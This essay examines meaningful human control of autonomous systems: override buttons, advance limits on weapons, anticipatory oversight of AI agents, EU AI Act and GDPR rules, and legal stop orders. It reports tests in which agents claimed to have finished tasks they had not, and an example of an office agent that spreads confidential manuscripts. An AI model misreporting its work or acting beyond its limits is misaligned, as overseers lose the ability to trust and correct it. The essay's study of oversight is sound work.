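The theory also does not always require an override. If a machine responds to the right reasons by itself, and someone who understands it accepts responsibility for it, both conditions hold even when nobody can step in. A car's emergency braking might qualify, since it acts before the driver could correct it but engineers can know what it will brake for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still expected autonomous weapons to fail the tracking condition, because the weapons could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adapt to everything that matters morally on a battlefield.

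### Why engineers still want an override

According to the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), some form of human control over AI is always possible, and the questions are which form and how to assure it. A stop button is much easier to assure than tracking. Engineers can press the button in a range of conditions and measure how far the robot rolls before it stops. To test tracking, they would have to vary the relevant reasons and check that the robot's behaviour changes each time.

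Suppose a robot passes 3,000 staged tests in which a pedestrian appears in its path. A robot that fails one such test in a thousand still has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. At that failure rate, a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a day would average ten failures a day. The tests also cover only situations that somebody thought to stage. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on neatly written ethical cases but have trouble picking out what matters morally among irrelevant details.

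Reasons can also conflict. A passenger in a self-driving car may want to get home before a football match starts, but also to get home safely. Kozlovski discusses three proposals for deciding which reasons a machine should track. In one, Herman Veluwenkamp argues that it should track only normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action whatever the user wants. The car then wouldn't drive over a neighbour's flower bed, but it might not take a gambler to the casino either. Other philosophers would set moral limits on how the machine does its task, so that the car stays off lawns but takes its passengers wherever they choose.

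Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead rank reasons by how closely they bear on the action, from "proximal" ones, such as a wish to steer now, to "distal" ones, such as a plan to get home safely. In their example, a driver, Lucy, takes manual control and then fails to slow down for an obstruction. The car takes control back because their rule stops it from following a proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one. Lucy has lost the power to override the car, but they still consider it under meaningful human control because it serves her plan to get home safely.

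Kozlovski objects that all three proposals assume the reasons will settle what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't equally good either, because then a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the choice, and often it doesn't. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common, and gives the example of an officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages. Negotiation and punishment may both be defensible. Giving each consideration a numerical weight would produce a precise answer, but the precision wouldn't make it right.

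When the reasons don't settle a choice between two acceptable options, a machine does no wrong whichever it picks, so this isn't much of a problem for safety. It is a bigger problem for the idea that tracking reasons can replace human choice. Suppose a hospital's software recommends giving a donated organ to patient A when the reasons don't settle whether A or B should get it. The software can't have picked A by tracking the reasons alone, so something else, such as a weighting chosen by its designers, must have decided it. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option. A doctor who can overrule the software can make that commitment even when the software has made no mistake. The hospital could also adopt a rule in advance, such as giving the organ to whoever has waited longest, in which case the people who chose the rule would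 have made the decision.

The best argument for an override is that a system that tracks reasons today may stop doing so tomorrow. A sensor may wear out, an update may introduce a bug, or a kind of vehicle that is new to the software may become common. Strictly speaking, a robot that would fail in tomorrow's street doesn't fully track the relevant reasons today, but nobody can know that yet. When it does fail, Tom can still help the pedestrian by pressing his button, while the theory only lets us conclude that people have lost meaningful control.

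### Matching responsibility to power

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to combine the two views. They propose four properties for any system in which people and AI work together, and illustrate them with a partly self-driving car and with software that scores video interviews of job applicants:

- The system has explicit moral limits as well as technical ones, and stays within them.
- The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, and of who is in control at the moment.
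- The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system.
- Each action of the machine has a traceable link to decisions by people who knew they were responsible.

The third property brings effective control into the philosophical theory. Drawing on work by Frank Flemisch and others, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority:

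$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}.$$

Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. Authority is what the person is allowed to do. A manager who signs off on the software's hiring recommendations without assessing anyone has the authority to choose, but has made little use of any ability to choose well. A driver may have the authority to take over but lack the ability because their attention has drifted or their skills have faded. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* describes a possible example, a 2019 crash in Florida. Jeremy Banner had switched on his Tesla's Autopilot ten seconds before a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road, and the car went under the trailer at full speed. He had the authority to brake at any moment, but he may not have been able to do so in time.

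The inequality works well as a check on unfair job descriptions. Ines, whose stop button doesn't work, should not be responsible for stopping the robot. But the three terms have no common unit. Tom stops 88% of the collisions that would otherwise happen, and no formula converts that into an amount of responsibility. A company could also satisfy the inequality by giving everyone no authority and no responsibility. The other properties have to rule this out, especially the one that links the machine's actions to responsible people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this link may be stricter than the original tracing condition, because it requires an explicit record. They developed the four properties through discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, so it still has to be tested whether systems with these properties are easier to control.

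Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman (2025) argue that designers have a duty to give operators the means to contest a machine's decisions. They propose building in "defeaters", information that counts against relying on a particular output. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the basis for the output. For instance, Tom's screen might warn him that low sun is dazzling the robot's camera. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong, such as a heat sensor reading that shows a warm body where the software reports a shadow.

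Defeaters would help Herbert more than additional veto power would. If the hiring software showed him that it rejects equally qualified Black women more often than other applicants, he would have a reason to use the authority he already has. But designers can supply defeaters only for errors they can anticipate or detect by other means, and operators still need time to read them.

### Can people control a weapon after letting go of it?

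Wood (2026) goes further and defends weapons that nobody can guide or recall after launch. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have called for human control over each individual attack. Wood considers this requirement a ban in disguise, because no weapon that works without live supervision could meet it. The requirement would also rule out defensive systems that militaries already use to shoot down incoming missiles, often with no human in or on the loop.

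Wood thinks people can have meaningful control by setting limits in advance. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules for a weapon, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks humans need to be in the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets using radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or farm machinery. The commander can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also require matches from several sensors before it attacks, and upload a list of markings that identify objects it must not strike. The commander needs some knowledge of the terrain to make these choices. For example, tanks on soft ground cause little vibration, so a weapon that always required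 a seismic match might never attack there.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such limits can achieve. Suppose the weapon attacks any heavy vehicle it finds, and a tractor enters the search area on average once every two hours by day and once every fifty hours at night. During a half-hour search, the chance that a tractor enters is about 22% by day and 1% at night. A six-hour search at night raises the chance to about 11%. The commander can therefore greatly reduce the risk to farmers by choosing when and for how long the weapon searches, even without being able to recall it.

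Wood also disputes the tracking condition. Suppose an office thermostat senses how warm its owner feels. The owner is wearing a thick sweater on the day a colleague visits who has a medical condition that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat cools the room because it has no information about the colleague. Wood argues that the owner still has meaningful control over the thermostat and has simply forgotten to think of the visitor. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has control over the gun and uses it criminally. Wood adds that if uncertainty about where the bullets land meant that the shooter had no control, every gust of wind would take control away from soldiers too.

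That last argument works only if control is all or nothing. A marksman whose bullet is moved a centimetre by the wind keeps nearly all of their control over where it lands, while someone who fires into the air has almost none. Wood would reply that we can never fully control outcomes, only our own actions and the processes we start. This is a good reason not to demand perfect control, but the farmer on the tractor still needs someone to have a high degree of control over where the weapon strikes. The commander's control over the launch protects the farmer only if it provides that degree of control.

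Wood accepts an arrangement in which a human sets the rules only if the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith, understand it, and can foresee what it will do. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, since their behaviour could drift from what the commander planned for. When these requirements are met, Wood calls the weapon "will-extending", because it carries out what the commander intends.

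Wood is more worried by "will-offloading" systems, such as software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst approves every strike, but comes to trust the software's judgement more than their own and ends up deferring to it on all of them. Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this. The same danger exists in the policy loop, where a commander who lets software choose the search area and the hours has handed over the decisions that were supposed to provide control.

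### Instructions for an office agent

Baum, Kiener and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents, using the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each action, she would lose most of the time she hoped to save. If she only reviewed overall statistics, she might miss what matters to her.

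The proposed solution is "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person overseeing it writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should consider, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Training can make the agent responsive to this agenda, while controls in and around its software block some actions regardless of the model's output. She later inspects what the agent did, revises the agenda and lets it continue.

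Inspection can reveal problems that no single action would show. Suppose the agent declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the request came late. Each refusal is reasonable, but after a week most of the refused requests have come from students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would never have agreed to that pattern, and she may not have known that she wanted students to have priority until she saw the agent neglect them. She can add that priority to the agenda, which protects next week's students, and perhaps offer new appointments to those the agent turned away.

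She can't always repair the damage. In the same example, the agent forwards unpublished manuscripts to colleagues who ask for them. It has a plausible reason each time, but after half a dozen emails confidential work is circulating widely. The agenda therefore also needs conditions that stop the agent partway, such as a requirement to ask her before sending any unpublished work.

Baum and colleagues therefore propose anticipatory oversight as a complement to live intervention. Unlike Wood, they rely on a person who can come back into the loop. They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if nobody acts on them. Inspection depends on an accurate record, and they cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Baum and colleagues think people should wait before using such agents for high-risk work if current systems can't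 support proper inspection and revision.

### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* favors dropping the word "control" for military robots. It argues that constant supervision wastes a robot's autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. It prefers mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves them to work out how. A good subordinate shows "disciplined initiative", adapting to events while staying true to the commander's intent.

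They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a communications dead zone, and it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

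The researchers present this as mission command working as it should, and in the story it does. But suppose the commander had set the 5% limit because friendly artillery was going to shell the area around the detour a few minutes later. The vehicle would have had the same orders, the same fallen tree and the same failed message, and the same decision could have killed the soldier. A human driver might have guessed that the limit had a reason, or might have known about the artillery from that morning's briefing. The researchers accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, doesn't apply to machines as it does to people.

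The commander could reduce this risk by separating limits that the vehicle may relax from limits that it may never break. For example, the vehicle could be allowed to arrive late but not to enter certain areas. It would also need an instruction for a blocked route with no radio contact, such as waiting under cover for three minutes and then turning back. Changing whether we call the relationship command or control doesn't make these decisions easier, because a commander who can't reach a robot depends on its limits either way.

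### The case that nobody planned for

All three proposals have trouble with hazards that the person setting the limits didn't foresee. Suppose every farmer in the district is out harvesting on the night of an attack because rain is forecast for the morning. Tractors appear as often as they do by day, so the chance that one enters the search area during a half-hour attack is 22% instead of 1%. If the commander launches twenty weapons into similar areas that night, they can expect about four to encounter a tractor, although they had planned for a one-in-five chance that any would.

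A recall command would help here even though nobody had foreseen the harvest. An operator who sees headlights moving slowly up and down a field can call the weapons back. If recalls work seven times in ten, the risk for each weapon falls from 22% to under 7%. The operator decides later than the commander and can see what has happened since, so they don't need to be wiser. The robot in the off-switch game had much the same reason to wait.

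Advance limits can also protect against surprises if they restrict what the machine can do. Wood points out that a weapon with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away, and that one carrying a single grenade can't bring down a large building. These limits hold whatever goes wrong with the targeting software. A refund agent whose bank account contains only €500 can't lose more than that, even through an unforeseen bug. By contrast, the instruction to attack only at night stops protecting farmers if they start going out after dark.

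If the worst a machine can do within such hard limits is acceptable, people can reasonably let it run without an override. The shop, for example, may decide it can afford to lose €500. An override also adds nothing when people are too slow to use it, as with a missile two seconds from its target. In other cases, setting limits beforehand is not enough to justify giving up the override. A weapon with one grenade can still kill a family, and if it circles for half an hour, someone has time to notice them and stop the attack.

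An override also creates risks. The operator may recall the weapons from real tanks, an enemy may learn to fake the recall signal, and the designers may set the limits less carefully because they expect the operator to catch mistakes, as Uber did. The case for an override in a particular machine therefore depends on how often it would prevent harm and how often it would cause harm.

### Where the parties really disagree

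Some of these writers care most about preventing harm, and others about keeping a responsible human behind every use of a machine. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue for putting harm prevention first. They say that a machine has a "control gap" if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, and that such gaps matter because they expose others to unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home without hitting anyone, while a sober and careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes may have none. They list meaningful human control as only one way to close a gap, alongside safety engineering and regulation.

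Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also reject the common worry that machines create "responsibility gaps", in which someone ought to take the blame but nobody can. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can't be a reason to do something impossible. So either somebody is to blame, perhaps an engineer who was careless months earlier, or blame isn't fitting. This argument depends on how they define a gap, and a grieving family might still feel that something is missing. But it suggests that finding someone to blame is a poor aim for design, since a machine can be very dangerous even when it is obvious who is at fault.

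Baum and colleagues accept that control should keep risk acceptable, but they also want someone to be answerable. If a confidential draft leaks in a way that nobody could have foreseen, they hold that the head of the research group still owes the people affected an explanation, even though she did nothing wrong. The two aims can require different designs, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the other. Automatic brakes that stop a car before anyone can react may save a pedestrian without any human making a decision about that pedestrian. A commander who personally signs for a weapon that can't be recalled is answerable for it, but this gives no protection if something unexpected happens after launch.

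The parties also differ about what people are supposed to control. Tom controls a single action when he stops one robot in front of one pedestrian. Wood's commander controls a policy, which affects how often a kind of mistake happens but not whether it happens on a given night. If a hundred attacks each have a 1% chance of hitting a tractor, the commander can expect one such mistake, and can halve the expected number by halving the length of each search. Article 36 can accept these figures and still object that nobody could have spared the farmer who drove into the field after the launch. Wood can agree and reply that the same is often true of artillery.

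For many machines, the policy matters more than the power to intervene. Nobody needs to supervise each adjustment of a thermostat, and a city may save more lives by lowering the speed limit for delivery robots than by hiring more supervisors like Tom. But when one mistake can kill and there is still time to prevent it, good average results don't justify leaving everyone unable to try. Even if the commander chose the search area carefully and so has reason to expect few mistakes, that doesn't justify leaving out the recall link. It would be relevant if the link would let the enemy locate the weapon, or if operators had made things worse in trials, and people could check either claim.

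## What do laws and military rules require, and who is answerable?

If a rule requires only that a human take part, a company can comply by hiring Ines, even though her stop button doesn't work. To comply with a rule that requires effective control, the company would have to reconnect the button and make sure she can use it in time. Some existing rules are clearly of one kind or the other, but others are harder to classify.

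### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out its main requirement for human oversight in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who can repay a loan. The provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

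Suppose a bank's software approves and refuses loans by itself, and an employee called Marta oversees it. Article 14 requires the provider to enable her to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. If the software learned mostly from the records of salaried customers, Marta needs to know this so that she can watch for odd refusals of freelancers. She also needs to know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or that the applicant ranks above 70% of the others.

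The provider must also enable Marta to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. This is the weakest item on the list, since someone can know about automation bias and still defer to the software. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, which would do little for an overseer with 400 loans to review by five o'clock.

Another clause requires that Marta be able to choose not to use the system in a particular case, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. If the software refuses an applicant, she can disregard the refusal and assess the application herself, or override it by approving the loan. Reversing an output that has already taken effect can be much harder. If she grants the loan a week later, the applicant may already have lost the house they wanted to buy.

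Finally, Marta must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". If she stops the software with 300 applications half processed, somebody has to find out which customers have had an answer and which loans have been paid out. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, calls for "operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". This favours an enforced stop over a request that the software could override.

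Together, these clauses come close to describing effective control, and a dead button like Ines's would not satisfy them. They fit Baum and Laux's view that the article requires a switch, but one paragraph also requires gates. If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a street camera to a list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The paragraph requires more than the presence of two people, because clicking "confirm" without looking does not verify a match.

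The provider has to enable oversight as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", but the article does not set a standard of success, such as the share of errors Marta has to catch. Perez adds that the Act does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. A deployer must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may present a risk. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer may have no independent way of discovering the risk.

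None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July and is in force. By October, only one of the missing standards had appeared, on quality management.

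Delivery robots may fall under other rules, because the same law takes machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, the European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation. That regulation could then contain both the duty to let someone oversee a delivery robot and the rules on its stop controls.

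### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if a law allows them, or if the person explicitly consents.

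Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was present in the chain of decision. It therefore seems to call for a gate, and a bank might think it could comply by having a clerk click "approve" on every decision. They think Article 14's switch may protect people better.

The 2018 guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities address this loophole by requiring meaningful involvement, rather than a token gesture, from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, Article 22 still applies to the bank if its clerk never reviews the decisions. When Article 22 permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

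In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase some of the data behind it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

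The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate, and SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to.

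Under the judgment, it matters how much each party influences the outcome, not only who acts last. The lender issues every refusal, but the score may already have decided the outcome. It is still unclear how much influence the score must have to meet the "strongly" standard. Suppose a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The score may have decided those cases, or the lender may have read every file and found 98 bad risks. An inspector could find out by giving the lender the same files with higher scores. If 90 of the refusals became approvals, the score had decided most of the refusals.

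### Why "judgment" is not "control"

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The best-known military rule is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Judgment here concerns the decision to use force, and a commander can make that decision well without keeping any control afterwards. Wood's commander plans a launch carefully, then releases a weapon that nobody can call back. The operator in the American delegation's example controls every strike but approves each one by reflex, with hardly any judgment. The American position is that "appropriate" is a flexible word because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation.

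The Directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The weapon can comply by stopping itself, so the clause doesn't require that a human be able to stop it. The clause helps if the weapon strays out of its search area, but it doesn't protect a farmer who drives into that area during the permitted hours, because the weapon is still within all its limits.

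The Directive defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but it doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be one. It requires more than Ines could provide, including trained operators, understandable displays and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These requirements improve the decision to launch, but they don't guarantee that anyone has effective control afterwards.

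States accepted a stricter rule for a simpler weapon in a Hague Convention of 1907, which requires an unanchored contact mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. Nobody has to find and recall the mine, because it becomes safe by default. The rule does not protect a ship that hits the mine during that hour.

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding one by 2026. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to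 a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The choice of words will matter in those two years. A 2025 draft from the expert group combined both terms, calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed more specific requirements, including limits on where and how long a weapon operates and human supervision that lets people intervene and deactivate it in time. A strict rule of that kind would exclude a weapon that nobody can recall, which a rule about judgment alone could allow.

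International lawyers also use "effective control" for a different test. Since the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, that test has been whether a state directed or controlled the particular operations in which an armed group broke the law.

### Can a court stop an AI agent?

Marta's stop button under Article 14 is for the overseer, and Perez notes that no public authority may press it. Courts and agencies can still order a company to stop, but a judge's order works only through someone who has effective control over the system. Perez mainly argues that for an AI agent there may be no such person, because different firms can each stop only part of it.

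Suppose a court orders a shop to halt its refund agent. Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, which in this case would look like this:

| What someone stops | Who can usually do it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The company that provides the model | Refunds that the model has already ordered |
| The agent's access to the bank | The shop | Attempts to pay through another channel |
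| The server that runs the agent's program | The shop or its cloud company | A new copy on another server |
| The servers that run the model | The company that provides the model | The program, with its requests already sent |
| The processors underneath | A chip maker or regulator, if the chips allow it | Payments already at the bank |
| The electricity | The data centre or power company | Payments already at the bank, perhaps without a record of them |

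Even if the shop obeys the court in good faith, refunds may still go out. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible, and only three of those apply to a system in operation. None provides for stopping a system in several places at once.

Older disputes over software show other ways an order can fail. The photo company Everalbum trained a face-recognition model on pictures it had collected without proper consent. Deleting only the pictures would have left it with the model, so the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, ordered it to delete the model too. But the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement. In a case brought by Epic Games, a court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside shops. Apple allowed the links, but the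 judge held it in contempt for charging a commission on the purchases and adding a warning screen that the judge found it had designed to put customers off.

An order can also stop more than it requires. On 12 June 2026 the American government told Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it didn't restore full access until July.

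Perez also wants orders to cover what happens after a halt, and a railway accident shows why. In 2013 a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its locomotive caught fire. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters shut the locomotive down, which cut the air supply to the brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, so it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on securing stopped trains.

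To find out how often anyone stops harmful AI, Perez had two AI models code 1,400 reported incidents, and excluded 187 in which the AI was only incidental to the harm. In about 80% of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system. Courts stopped it in 41, or about 3%. In 632 of the incidents without a stop, stopping the system had been possible, but the means or the authority to do so was missing. Perez classed 506 of these gaps as legal, because somebody could have stopped the system but nobody had the authority to stop it or to demand that it be stopped.

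That figure depends on some debatable choices. Perez counted harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although reliably screening such content in advance isn't technically feasible. The two models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents. The database records reported harms, so it probably misses many cases in which someone stopped a system in time.

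The pattern reverses for autonomous systems, where 30 of 35 gaps were technical, so even a judge with full authority would often have had no means of stopping the system to order anyone to use. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents, too few for a confident conclusion about them. Even so, the figures are in tension with Perez's claim that stopping isn't fundamentally an engineering problem. They fit better with Perez's proposal that the law require every firm in control of one of the six places to maintain a working means of stopping there.

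Courts are slow and act only when someone brings a case, so Perez would also give an agency emergency power to order these firms to act. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, set the conditions for restarting and expire unless renewed. The firms would have to agree on a joint plan before the agent goes into use, and they would need a way to check that a stop order is genuine. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security some of this power, but it has not passed.

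An official could misuse an emergency power of this kind to silence a service that the government dislikes. The requirement to give reasons, the expiry date and prompt review by a court reduce that danger but don't remove it, because a wrongful stop of even three days can ruin a small company.

### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

When nobody stops a machine in time, the person closest to it often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

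One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control panel showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators believed it was shut and made the problem worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. The designers had built a panel that misled the operators, but it was easy to call the mistake operator error.

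A crumple zone can come about by accident, or a company can create one on purpose. Perez cites a warning by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price that designers have an incentive to keep a human in the loop, even one who can't do anything useful, because the human can absorb liability.

Not every operator who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. She could probably have braked in time if she had been watching, so some blame seems fair. But Uber had removed many other protections, so it is harder to see why she alone should have been charged. After Knight Capital's trading disaster, the American financial regulator fined the firm, not the technician who missed a server.

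The opposite worry is that nobody is answerable, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) could happen with autonomous weapons. If a weapon that makes its own choices commits what would otherwise be a war crime, the programmer can say they warned it was unpredictable, the commander can say they didn't choose the target, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

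The two worries can arise from the same accident. An investigator who refuses to blame a helpless operator may find that everyone else involved made only a small and reasonable contribution. Sparrow's argument is weaker than it looks, though, because a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon can be blamed for choosing to take that risk. The law can also make a company pay for harm without finding anyone guilty.

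### Give operators power, or move the liability?

One remedy for crumple zones is to give the person at the controls real power over what the system does. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one. Operators there can no longer be blamed for failing to shut down a unit when only a manager could have ordered it.

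People who can override a system may not do so even when the rules require it, so it would be unwise to install an override and assume that they will use it as the manual prescribes. Pilots, for example, are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have the controls, training and authority to do so. Yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report that they do it in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings end safely, which is presumably part of why crews keep attempting them.

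The other remedy is to make the companies that design and deploy a system pay for the harm it causes, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet of delivery robots has 20 collisions a year, each costing €50,000, and that a better sensor would prevent 15 of them for €300,000 a year. The sensor would avoid €750,000 of harm. The company saves €300,000 by doing without the sensor if the victims bear the costs and the supervisors take the blame, but it saves €450,000 by buying the sensor if it has to pay for every collision.

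Legislators have begun to move liability in this direction. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it could have supplied a safety update and didn't. That rule fits the delivery robot's programmer, who can't stop the robot in time but can still send out a corrected version. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not purely financial losses, so a shop couldn't use it to recover mistaken refunds.

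Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 ties liability to whether the person or the car is driving at the time. While an approved car drives itself, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, and the company behind the self-driving system is answerable to the regulator. If the car asks the person to take over, the immunity lasts through a set transition period. This is unfair if the period is shorter than many drivers need, because they could then be prosecuted for what the car does before they are able to control it.

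Moving liability can also put it on the wrong party. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties. The original developer then owes the new provider only cooperation and reasonable technical access, even if it still runs the model on its own servers. Perez points out that this can pass the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system. Compensation also can't undo a death, and liability does little to deter a company that can't pay.

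The remedies work best together, with each person or company answering for what they could have changed. The programmer's employer can answer for a fault that better testing would have found, and the delivery company for Ines's button not working. If Tom leaves his desk for a cigarette while his robot is on the street, he bears some responsibility. But if the company gives him forty robots to watch and he misses a pedestrian on one of the screens, the company is at fault.
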